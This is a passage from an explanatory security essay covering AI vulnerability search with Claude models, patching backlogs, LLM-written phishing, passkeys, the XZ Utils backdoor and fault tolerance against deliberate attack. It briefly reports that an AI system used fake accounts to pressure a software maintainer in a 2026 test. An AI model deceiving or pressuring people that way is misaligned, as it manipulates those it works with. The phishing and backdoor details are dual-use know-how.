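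*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a stronger model and a more organized search. Claude first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Starting with the highest-rated files, the team then gave each file to a separate copy of the model with a short request to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, formed a hypothesis, and ran the program to test it. A final copy judged whether each report was real and important enough to pass on.

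Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let outsiders crash machines over the network. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library so heavily fuzzed that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz it. A counter in the code could reach a number that also meant "empty", but no ordinary video comes close to it.

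Confirmation rates are high where an oracle exists. Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent it from Opus 4.6's search of the Firefox browser. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Among companies with early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version using Opus 4.6, and Cloudflare counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it rated high or critical (The Decoder gives both figures).

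Most of these numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, and raw counts can be misleading. In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered several totals on its public disclosure page because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. This correction doesn't cast doubt on the flaws that maintainers have confirmed and fixed, some of which had survived decades of testing.

### Whether reading code requires a model of people

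A fuzzer has no model of minds, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Carlini and colleagues wrote in February that Opus 4.6 "reads and reasons about code the way a human researcher would". A STEM AI might not be able to do the same.

The model used some knowledge of programmers. In Ghostscript, it relied on the fact that people who fix a mistake in one place often leave it in another. A system could learn this as a pattern in code, from programs and their revision histories, without representing what anyone was thinking. But those histories contain comments, names and explanations of what people meant to do, and removing all of these would also remove clues to where the flaws are. The 2026 results don't show how much the clues matter, because every model in these searches had learned from ordinary human text.

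Knowledge of attackers played a much smaller part, and the model never had to predict which flaw a criminal would look for. A file scored 1 if it only defined constants, and 5 if it processed raw data from the internet or checked users' identities. This scoring is a capability model because it considers where an outsider's input can go and what it could affect there. The final filter removed technically valid bugs that would affect one user in a million, which requires some idea of how people use the software.

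### Bugs that only the designers would recognize

The successes so far mostly involve memory errors, for which a good oracle exists. General oracles can check only facts that are true of all programs, according to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and most bugs don't cause a crash.

No oracle could catch every logic bug from the software alone, because it would also need the rules the software is supposed to enforce. Suppose two hospitals run identical record systems. One hospital allows nurses to open records from any ward, and the other forbids it. If the software lets a nurse open a record from another ward, it is working properly at the first hospital and has a bug at the second. An oracle that uses only the code and the run must give the same answer for both hospitals, so it is wrong about one of them.

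Anthropic's December 2026 study, which supplied the previous section's definition of logic bugs, measured how much difference it makes to know the rule the code is supposed to follow. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the setup. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed code for 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite (a database) and three libraries for compression and images. In "blind" trials the model had to work out the rule for itself, and in "informed" trials the researchers told it the rule. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug for each method. A bug counted as found if some input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

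The study compared four methods. In code review, the model read and tested the code without a set procedure. In informal proofs, it tried to argue step by step that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed. In the other two, it directed a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine.

| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
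| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found all 13 bugs while reviewing the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them, so the symbolic execution result depended more on code review than the table shows.

Knowing the broken rule nearly doubled the success of code review and more than doubled that of informal proofs. The rule described what the designers intended and included nothing about attackers, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked knowledge of intent. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of that knowledge, because naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look. A fairer test would give the model every rule the program should follow and let it find the broken one. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, so the rare input was still an obstacle for random search.

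Newer models are better at working out the rules. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remember some of the old bugs. The set is also small, and the intended behavior of compression and image formats is easier to infer than a hospital's access policy because the formats have published standards.

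Claude found previously unknown bugs in current software, which it could not have recalled from its training data. In macOS, a helper program for managing files let any local user take ownership of system files and gain full control of the machine. Apple's newer hardware memory protections did not prevent this, because the program never misused memory. According to Antipov, the proof method also found more than a hundred correctness violations in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside it. One of them dated from 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges. Apple has fixed the macOS flaw, and the kernel developers have been releasing fixes for the Linux ones.

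In the earlier *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties that should always hold, and test them on generated inputs. A typical property is that decoding encoded data gives back the original. The model sometimes guessed the properties wrongly. It produced 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each. In one, it reported that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that can't produce them, and the maintainers fixed the bug.

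Maaz and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 reports from the top 80% by the model's own scoring, and judged 56% to be valid bugs. One false alarm concerned LookupDict, a Python class whose name and structure suggested that it should work like an ordinary dictionary. It didn't, but its maintainer had already said that it was never meant to. In another case, the model tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For some years it didn't, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also give dates in the older Julian calendar. The two researchers who scored the sample often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

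By contrast, the 112 Firefox reports were all correct. The models and the software differ, so the gap isn't a clean measurement, but it clearly arises because AddressSanitizer can confirm whether a memory error is real, while only the maintainers could say what LookupDict was for. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in the security proofs discussed earlier. A bad reduction doesn't cause a crash, so the paper's system grades its findings against written guidance, which human experts revise whenever they meet a case it doesn't cover.

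Writing the guesses down makes them easier to check. *Code-Augur*, a system from the National University of Singapore, has a language model state the conditions under which it considers a piece of code safe and insert them into the program as automatic checks. A fuzzer then tries to violate them. In GPSD, a program that reads satellite-positioning receivers, the model inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of the array that stores them. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that the maintainers fixed one overflow there, but the check showed that about ten other components could still cause the same problem. In tests limited to known vulnerabilities with an input that reproduces them, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than its rivals, including ATLANTIS (*Code-Augur*, 2026).

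If the model misunderstands the code, though, it writes that misunderstanding into the program. The system also starts by drawing up a threat model from the project's documentation, and every later step depends on it. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes that a human expert set the threat model's boundaries, mainly by deciding which inputs and components to distrust, a decision that again concerns what outsiders can reach.

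### Which flaws to fix first

Predictions about attackers become useful after the search, when there are more flaws than staff can fix at once. Suppose the hospital can fix only one of two flaws this week. The first would let attackers expose every patient record, and the second would let them take down the booking page. Managers score these harms at 1,000 and 20. The chance that attackers will use the flaw this month is about 0.1% for the first and 40% for the second, so the expected harms are 1 and 8. The hospital would fix the booking page flaw first if it trusts these estimates, but the records flaw first if it assumes the worst case.

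Defenders get such estimates from two main public sources. The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), run by an international association of security teams called FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on records of past attacks and uses facts such as the flaw's age, the vendor, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a simpler list of flaws that attackers have already used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Defenders who prioritize those flaws are predicting that attackers will keep using what has worked.

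Both are behavioral models, although neither represents what an individual attacker believes or wants. EPSS roughly gives the *p(a | d)* of the first section, averaged over attackers and targets everywhere. A program can sort a repair list by that number without representing attackers, much as the password program used its blocklist. But the averages may not apply to a hospital that one group has singled out. They also cover only published flaws, so they can't help a vendor prioritize thousands of flaws that a language model has just found and nobody else has seen. And they depend on how much money and effort attacks took in the past, which AI is changing.

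Security certificates can rely on an even older estimate of the effort an attack takes. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that allows a product to ship with known flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certified level assumes. Evaluators reconsider a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks come to require less time or expertise.

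Without a model of attackers' behavior, defenders could still rank flaws by how easily outsiders can reach them and how much damage each flaw could cause. This would put some flaws near the top that no one was ever going to exploit. How much that matters depends on how many flaws the defenders can fix.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Some of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers, partly to avoid overwhelming volunteers. Large companies struggled too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix the flaws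 the model had found in its code.

Sistany argues that the main constraint has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. The most important figure is therefore the share of known flaws that a company fixes before it ships a product, but this is rarely measured. The best public figures instead cover organizations that install other people's patches. Verizon's 2026 data, which Sistany cites, show that these organizations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. They don't seem to have slowed down on the flaws they did close, though. The security company Qualys found that the median time for those stayed at nine days by its own measure, while the number of cases grew by 78%.

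Sistany doubts that repair will catch up even if AI also writes the patches, because writing the patch is often a small part of the work. Developers also have to check that it breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release, and customers have to install it. Sistany acknowledges that this is an argument, not a measurement, and that it fails if writing patches turns out to be most of the work. The flaws that remain may also be worse than average, because teams tend to do the easy repairs first and leave mistakes in a system's basic design, which can be especially useful to attackers. A company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws would then be one of the most valuable things an attacker could steal from it.

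AISLE, which sells vulnerability detection, disputes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery has become cheap. It argues that each better tool exposes flaws that earlier ones couldn't find, and that brokers keep paying more for the rarest flaws, up to $9 million for a way into an iPhone. This fits Böhme and Falk's result, with each new method starting its own curve of rising costs. AISLE's argument also doesn't contradict Sistany's, since a company can have more ordinary flaws than it can fix while the rarest ones remain expensive to find.

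### A flaw finder serves whoever holds it

An attacker could use any of these search methods. A STEM AI's lack of knowledge about people would not stop anyone from asking it to find flaws in someone else's software. It may even make refusing harder, because the system could not judge whether the person asking maintains the program or plans to attack it.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, because developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. They are less sure about the transition, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) explains that the risk is highest when users can direct the model themselves, so the company built the successor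 model into products that return only a suggested patch or a security alert.

By September it had relaxed one of these limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, says the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but safeguards still block other risky cybersecurity work. Only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can directly access the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1. Vetting means judging what someone will do with the findings, and here the people running the system make that judgment on the model's behalf.

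## What happens when attackers target people instead of machines?

The hospital could remove every flaw from its login service and still lose its patient records, because some people have to be able to open them. In *social engineering*, an attacker deceives or pressures one of those people into acting for them. The machines then work as specified, because the instructions come from someone authorized to give them.

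### How often deception works

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% the previous year. This measure includes any breach to which someone contributed without meaning harm, so it covers much more than deception. According to a chart from the previous edition reproduced by the security company DomainTools, credential abuse played a part in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, mistakes in 14% and people's interaction with malware in 7%, with some overlap. In the 2026 edition, Verizon classifies 16% of all breaches mainly as social engineering.

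Language models have made convincing deception easier to produce. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails, which try to lure readers into clicking a link, on 101 people. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts wrote for each target and fully automated emails both got 54%, and automated emails with some human help got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher figures could be off by 20 percentage points, and the AI may have been somewhat better or worse than the experts. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance.

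*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with about 7,700 people. Given only an email address, the researchers' program searched the web for it and wrote a message based on what it found. Phishing Tackle, which sells phishing training, reports that personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an attacker could write to all 5,000 of the hospital's employees for about $150.

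Breach statistics don't yet clearly show an effect from cheaper phishing. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may help weak attackers write better without making them more successful against organizations. But a steady share of a growing number of breaches could mean that more phishing attacks succeeded, and the data end in October 2025.

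### Training people to spot phishing

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Two large field trials suggest that this achieves little. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., ETH Zurich, 2021) describes one that followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who received the training were more likely to fall for later phishing emails than those who didn't.

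*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned them to four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. How recently employees had completed their annual security course made no significant difference.

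The effect is small partly because few people read the lesson. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

Another reason is that susceptibility is widespread, not limited to a few gullible people. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The study's figures work out to an average failure rate of about 13% per email. If every employee had been equally likely to click, nearly two thirds would have clicked at least once. The actual 56% is lower, so some people are more careful than others, but most of the workforce was at risk from the right message.

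These trials counted clicks, which are less serious than handing over a password, and tested only training as employers commonly deliver it. They also covered only email. Verizon found a median failure rate of 2% in simulated attacks by phone and text message, compared with 1.4% by email, though it had data on only 35 such phone-based campaigns.

Lain and colleagues did find that when staff could report suspicious emails, the company detected new phishing campaigns quickly and with little extra work. People kept reporting throughout the trial. Preventing the first click at the hospital would take good judgment from all 5,000 employees, but if one of them reports an email, the IT department can delete it from everyone's inbox.

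### How passkeys remove the secret

The other approach is to leave a deceived person with nothing useful to give away. A *passkey* replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key signs messages, and the public key lets anyone check the signatures without being able to produce them. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. When a nurse registers, her phone creates a key pair for the address hospital.example. It sends the public key to the login service and stores the private key together with the address.
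2. When she logs in, the service sends her browser a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The browser checks the address of the page making the request, and allows only a passkey stored for that address.
4. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs data that include the challenge and the address.
5. The service checks the signature and confirms that the challenge and address are the right ones.

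Suppose an email sends her to hospita1.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. She may not notice the difference, but the browser will find no passkey for that address. A thief who runs the fake page can fetch a real challenge from the hospital and pass it on, but her phone won't sign it for the wrong site. Recording an old login doesn't help the thief either, because the next challenge will be different. Codes sent by text message lack this protection, because she could type one into the fake page and the thief could use it on the real site before it expires.

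The design assumes that an attacker can build any website and persuade the nurse of anything, so nobody has to predict which story will work. But it relies on her phone and browser not being compromised. Malware on her computer could still take over the session after she logs in.

Hardware security keys bind logins to addresses in the same way as passkeys and have a longer record. In the summer of 2022, similar text-message attacks hit two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Attackers used stolen passwords to enter Twilio's internal systems. Three Cloudflare employees also typed their passwords into a fake page, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare required security keys. Google began requiring the keys in 2017 and said the following year that none of its more than 85,000 employees had reported a successful phishing attack on a work account since the change. Both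 results are consistent with the keys' design, though the companies reported them themselves and neither was a controlled trial.

### Attacks that go around the login

A passkey protects only the login that uses it. If the nurse loses her phone, someone has to give her a new way to log in, and an attacker can pretend to be her and ask for the same help. The callers described in the first section registered their own device as an employee's second login factor. Attackers who have a password can also keep sending approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner gives in and taps "yes".

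In June 2025, Google documented a version of this that passkeys wouldn't have stopped. Callers posing as IT support told employees at various companies to open a settings page in Salesforce, a service that stores customer records, and approve a new application. The application was an altered copy of a Salesforce tool for exporting data, and the attackers used it to copy the records. Checking the address wouldn't have helped, because the employees were logged in to the real site. In August, Google said a similar attack had reached one of its own Salesforce databases, eight years after it began requiring security keys.

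In another common method that Verizon describes, attackers sign an employee up for so much spam that the inbox becomes unusable. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then offers assistance over Microsoft Teams and asks to share the employee's screen. The intruder ends up controlling a computer that is already logged in, often with a remote-support tool the company approved. Overall, *pretexting*, in which the attacker talks the victim through an invented situation, was the first step in 6% of breaches.

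Defenders can remove some of these decisions too. The hospital could let only two administrators connect new applications to its records. Its software could prevent help-desk staff from issuing a new passkey until the employee who needs it shows a badge in person, so a caller who persuaded the staff still wouldn't get one. To find these decisions, the engineer has to list every way to gain or regain access, then assume that an attacker will use the weakest.

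Stricter rules can also lock out legitimate users. A doctor whose phone breaks at three in the morning may need a patient's records immediately. A spare key in a locked drawer on the ward would help, but someone must be able to open the drawer. Because some exceptions will always remain, BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute involved in the study by Czybik and colleagues, recommends assuming that attackers will eventually compromise some accounts and planning how to contain them. The hospital could, for example, limit how many records one account can open in an hour.

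### The XZ Utils backdoor

The most elaborate known attack on a software developer's trust involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. The next spring, two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, started complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing the project to someone else. Their email addresses appear nowhere else online, and Cox thinks they were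 probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. (An AI system also used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer in a 2026 test, which a later section covers.)

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 released a new version for the first time. That June, another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts. Jia Tan, citing a technical incompatibility, then had Google's fuzzing service turn the feature off in its tests of XZ Utils.

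In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in two files that looked like damaged or compressed test data. The code did nothing until a modified build script extracted it. The script appeared only in the *tarball*, the packaged archive that many Linux distributions used to build the software, and not in the project's public repository, where people read the code. On some of these systems, the SSH login program loads part of XZ Utils indirectly. The backdoor used Jansen's feature to replace one of the functions SSH uses to check keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

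Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. On March 29 he published the cause in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then the backdoored versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

### What would have caught it?

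Judging Jia Tan's motives would have been hard because, as *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) points out, the attacker's wide involvement in the project looked much like an enthusiastic volunteer's. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) nevertheless looks for warning signs in how contributors behave. This is difficult because attackers are so rare. Suppose one contributor in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious contributors and 1% of honest ones. It would wrongly flag about 1,100 people for every attacker it caught.

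Technical checks can examine the software and ignore the contributor. Some people recommended *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical program. But Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues warn in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) that this doesn't help if everyone starts from the same compromised tarball, because they will all reproduce the backdoor.

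Comparing builds from two sources works better. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built XZ Utils once from the tarball and once from the public repository. The two libraries were identical for a clean version, but for the backdoored version, the tarball's library was 48 kilobytes larger and contained an extra function. The difference appeared only after Malka changed a setting to activate the backdoor, which was designed for Debian and Fedora and stayed inactive on his system, NixOS. On those targeted systems, the same comparison could have raised an alarm even if nobody knew what the extra code was for.

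Distributions could also build directly from the repository, which would have left out the malicious script. In a sample of about 61 important Debian packages, Lins and colleagues found only 10 that used the archive generated automatically from the repository. But in the Debian mailing list discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that the attacker would then have put the script in the repository. Someone suggested in reply that more developers build and test from the repository, so one of them might have noticed the script sooner. Both checks remove a place to hide malicious code, but a worst-case attacker would look for another.

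Two-person review would have helped less than it seems. Collin had reviewed and reworked Jansen's feature, which looked like a harmless speed improvement. The test files were hard to review because the project had long said that many such files were handmade and had no readable source. The script wasn't in the repository, so a second person would have had to approve the tarball too. XZ Utils also had only two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker, so a rule requiring two approvals would have relied entirely on Collin, who was already overworked. If the project had added a third maintainer, it might have chosen Jansen.

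Such a rule therefore needs two independent people, and nobody can confirm their independence by reading code. Debian requires new package maintainers to meet existing ones and show identification. This makes it harder for one person to pose as several, though it can't stop two real people from cooperating. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records that participants at a US government meeting still wanted to know who had written their software and whether to trust those people.

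Two simpler rules would have blocked this attack at particular points. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of finished binary files, which would have exposed the hidden code to review. They also recommend running libraries such as XZ Utils in a *sandbox*, a compartment with few rights. A compression library loaded by a login program has little need for full control of the machine. On March 5, 2024, developers of the component that connected the two accepted a change that removed the connection, to cut unnecessary dependencies. According to Cox's timeline, this change would apparently have defeated the attack, although the person who wrote it wasn't trying to stop one.

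### Insiders

By 2024, Jia Tan was an insider with the same rights as an honest maintainer. Employees and other insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches that Verizon studied, down from 18% a year earlier. Many of these insiders had only made a mistake or taken a shortcut. Deliberate theft by an insider is harder to prevent with better logins, because the insider already has a valid passkey.

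Hospitals often require a second staff member to witness the handling of strong painkillers. The rule applies to everyone, so nobody has to guess which nurse might steal. The rule is weaker if a thief can choose the witness, but the hospital could prevent that by assigning witnesses at random. Patient records are harder to protect, because requiring a second person for every record would slow emergency care. The hospital can log each access and ask about unusual ones afterwards, but someone then has to judge whether a doctor who opened a neighbor's file had a good reason.

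### Knowing users and knowing attackers

These designs depend heavily on what users can understand and will put up with. Passkeys may be easier than passwords for many people. Microsoft reported in May 2025 that about 98% of passkey sign-in attempts succeeded, compared with 32% for passwords, though people who set up passkeys may be more comfortable with technology. Nurses on a ward share computers and wear gloves, and a 30-second login may lead them to leave one account open all day, as staff at the Swedish hospitals did. Volunteers who maintain software may not have time to review every release or anyone to share the work with.

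The engineer needs to know less about attackers. Knowing that they can copy websites, imitate colleagues, learn personal details and wait for years, the engineer can plan for the worst that each person's access allows them to do alone. The hospital can require that no one acting alone be able to copy every patient record or install new software on the login server. This rule gives the same protection whether someone tricks, bribes or threatens an employee, or the employee acts out of malice.

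A STEM AI could check that rule if given a list of permissions and forbidden actions. It could also design the passkey protocol or compare two builds of XZ Utils. But the rule protects less where one person must be able to act alone, such as a doctor opening an unconscious patient's file at night. The hospital still relies on the doctor's judgment, and an attacker who deceives the doctor can use the doctor's access.

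## Does protection against accidents also protect against deliberate attack?

Hospitals, power companies and airlines plan for accidental equipment failures. *Reliability engineering* is the study of how often parts fail and how to keep a system running when they do. It deals with materials, machines and weather, so a STEM AI could do most of it. If the same precautions also stopped saboteurs, defenders could protect a lot of infrastructure without thinking about saboteurs.

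### Failure rates and redundancy

Engineers usually start from a *failure rate*, λ, which they estimate from tests and service records. If the rate is constant, the chance that a part still works after time *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*). A controller that fails on average once every 1,000 months has a λ of 0.001 per month, so its chance of failing in any given month is about 0.001.

The standard remedy is *redundancy*, which means installing more parts than the system needs. Suppose the hospital has three such controllers, any one of which can start its emergency generator. If they fail independently and staff replace broken ones every month, the chance that all three fail in the same month is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which works out to about once in 83 million years.

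Now suppose all three controllers run the same software, and a flaw in it lets a certain message shut a controller down. An attacker who finds the flaw can send that message to all three and shut them all down. Adding a fourth identical controller would lower the calculated odds of all of them failing to one in a trillion, but the attacker would only have to send one more message.

Accidents can have shared causes too, such as a flood in the basement where all three controllers stand. Engineers often allow for this by assuming a fixed share of failures, β, affects every copy at once. If β is 1%, the chance of losing all three controllers is about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what it would be if failures were independent. But they estimate β from records of past breakdowns. If no uncompromised machine ever sends the harmful message, the controllers could run for decades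 without the flaw causing a failure that would appear in those records.

Buying controllers from three manufacturers helps, but less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs written separately from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Products from different companies may also include the same library, as thousands of packages included XZ Utils. Finding such overlaps requires an inventory of parts, which a machine could compile without considering who might exploit them.

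### The rule that any one part can fail

Power companies follow a rule called *N − 1*. A grid with *N* components must still meet all demand after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) reports that a grid operator may run the calculations used to check this thousands of times a day.

The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it holds even if an attacker chooses which component to disable, but it doesn't cover two or more components failing together. Engineers who analyze larger combinations often use *fault trees*, which identify the smallest sets of events that would disable a system. They accept the design if those sets are unlikely enough. Brown and colleagues, operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, object that these probabilities mean little when an attacker chooses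 the events. An engineering expert warned that simultaneous attacks on major parts of Ireland's grid could overwhelm it despite its safety margins (O'Keeffe 2026, *Ireland could face 'total blackout' after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns*).

### Random failures and targeted attacks on networks

In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured how much worse a chosen set of failures is than a random one, using computer models with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one model, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called *scale-free*, most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many.

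Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the scale-free network left the average distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, because random removal mostly hits nodes with few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance, and removing about 18% this way broke the network into small pieces. In the network with more evenly distributed links, random and targeted removal had similar effects.

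Albert and colleagues tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. They concluded that the internet's tolerance of accidents came with vulnerability to attack.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the internet's routers aren't arranged around hubs. A router can handle a limited amount of data per second, so one with thousands of connections can give each only a little. Engineers therefore put highly connected routers at the edges, where they collect traffic from homes and offices, and build the core from fast routers with few links. The academic network Abilene, whose full layout was public, joined 11 American cities this way.

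Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks with exactly the same distribution of links per node. The one built around hubs carried less than a hundredth as much traffic as the one built like Abilene. It also collapsed when they removed its hubs, while the Abilene-like network kept working after losing the routers whose loss would do the most damage, so counting links doesn't show which nodes matter.

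The two studies covered different things. Each node on the map that Albert and colleagues used was an independently run network, perhaps a whole telephone company, which an attacker couldn't remove by destroying one machine. Their result may still hold for that map, but it doesn't support the idea that destroying a few well-chosen routers would break the internet apart.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) confirmed in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* that attacks do more damage to power grids than accidents, but disputed how to measure the difference. They simulated 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. Losing ten random nodes blacked out 20% of demand on average, while losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%.

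Their simulation followed the physical laws of electric current. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, sometimes far away, and may overload them. A map of connections leaves this out. On the map, attacking nodes that lie on many shortest paths increased distances the most, and attacking nodes with many links caused the greatest loss of connections. Neither attack caused the worst blackouts in the simulation. Wang and Rong had argued in an earlier paper that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, and the paper attracted attention from the US government and press. In the simulation, such attacks caused blackouts of only 5%, smaller than those from random failures. Defenders who relied on the map could have spent their money on the wrong substations, and knowing more about attackers wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

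### Parts that give false answers

In every failure discussed so far, the failed part stopped working. Doyle and colleagues point out that the internet copes very well with parts that "fail off" in this way, because its designers allowed for any part to be missing. It is far more fragile when parts are "failing on", meaning they keep running but do harm, usually because someone has hijacked them.

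Computer scientists call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty part may do anything at all, including giving different answers to different parts of the system. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A system that tolerates such faults works whether the cause is a broken chip or a skilled saboteur, so its designers don't have to predict what a captured machine will do.

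Suppose the hospital stores the list of staff who may open its drug cabinets on several computers, called *replicas*. The hospital wants the list to stay correct even if an attacker controls one replica. An administrator numbers and signs each change, so the attacker's replica can hide a change but can't forge one.

Three replicas aren't enough. Because one may never answer, the system can't require more than two replies. Suppose the administrator removes a dismissed nurse from the list, and replicas A and C confirm the change while B is slow. That night the nurse tries a cabinet, which requests the current list. This time A is slow, so only B and C reply. Both send the old list, B because it never received the change and C because the attacker controls it, so the cabinet opens.

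With four replicas, three must confirm each change and three must answer each query. Any two groups of three share at least two members. The attacker controls at most one of them, so at least one honest replica reports the signed change and the cabinet stays shut.

The same argument gives the general rule. With *n* replicas, of which *f* may be faulty, the system can wait for only *n − f* replies. Two groups of that size share at least *n − 2f* members, and this overlap must be larger than *f* to include an honest one. So *n* must be greater than 3*f*, and the smallest number that works is 3*f* + 1. Tolerating two captured replicas takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten. If replicas could fail only by stopping, an overlap of one would be enough, and 2*f* + 1 would do. (Under stronger assumptions, such as a firm limit on how long messages can take, fewer replicas may suffice.)

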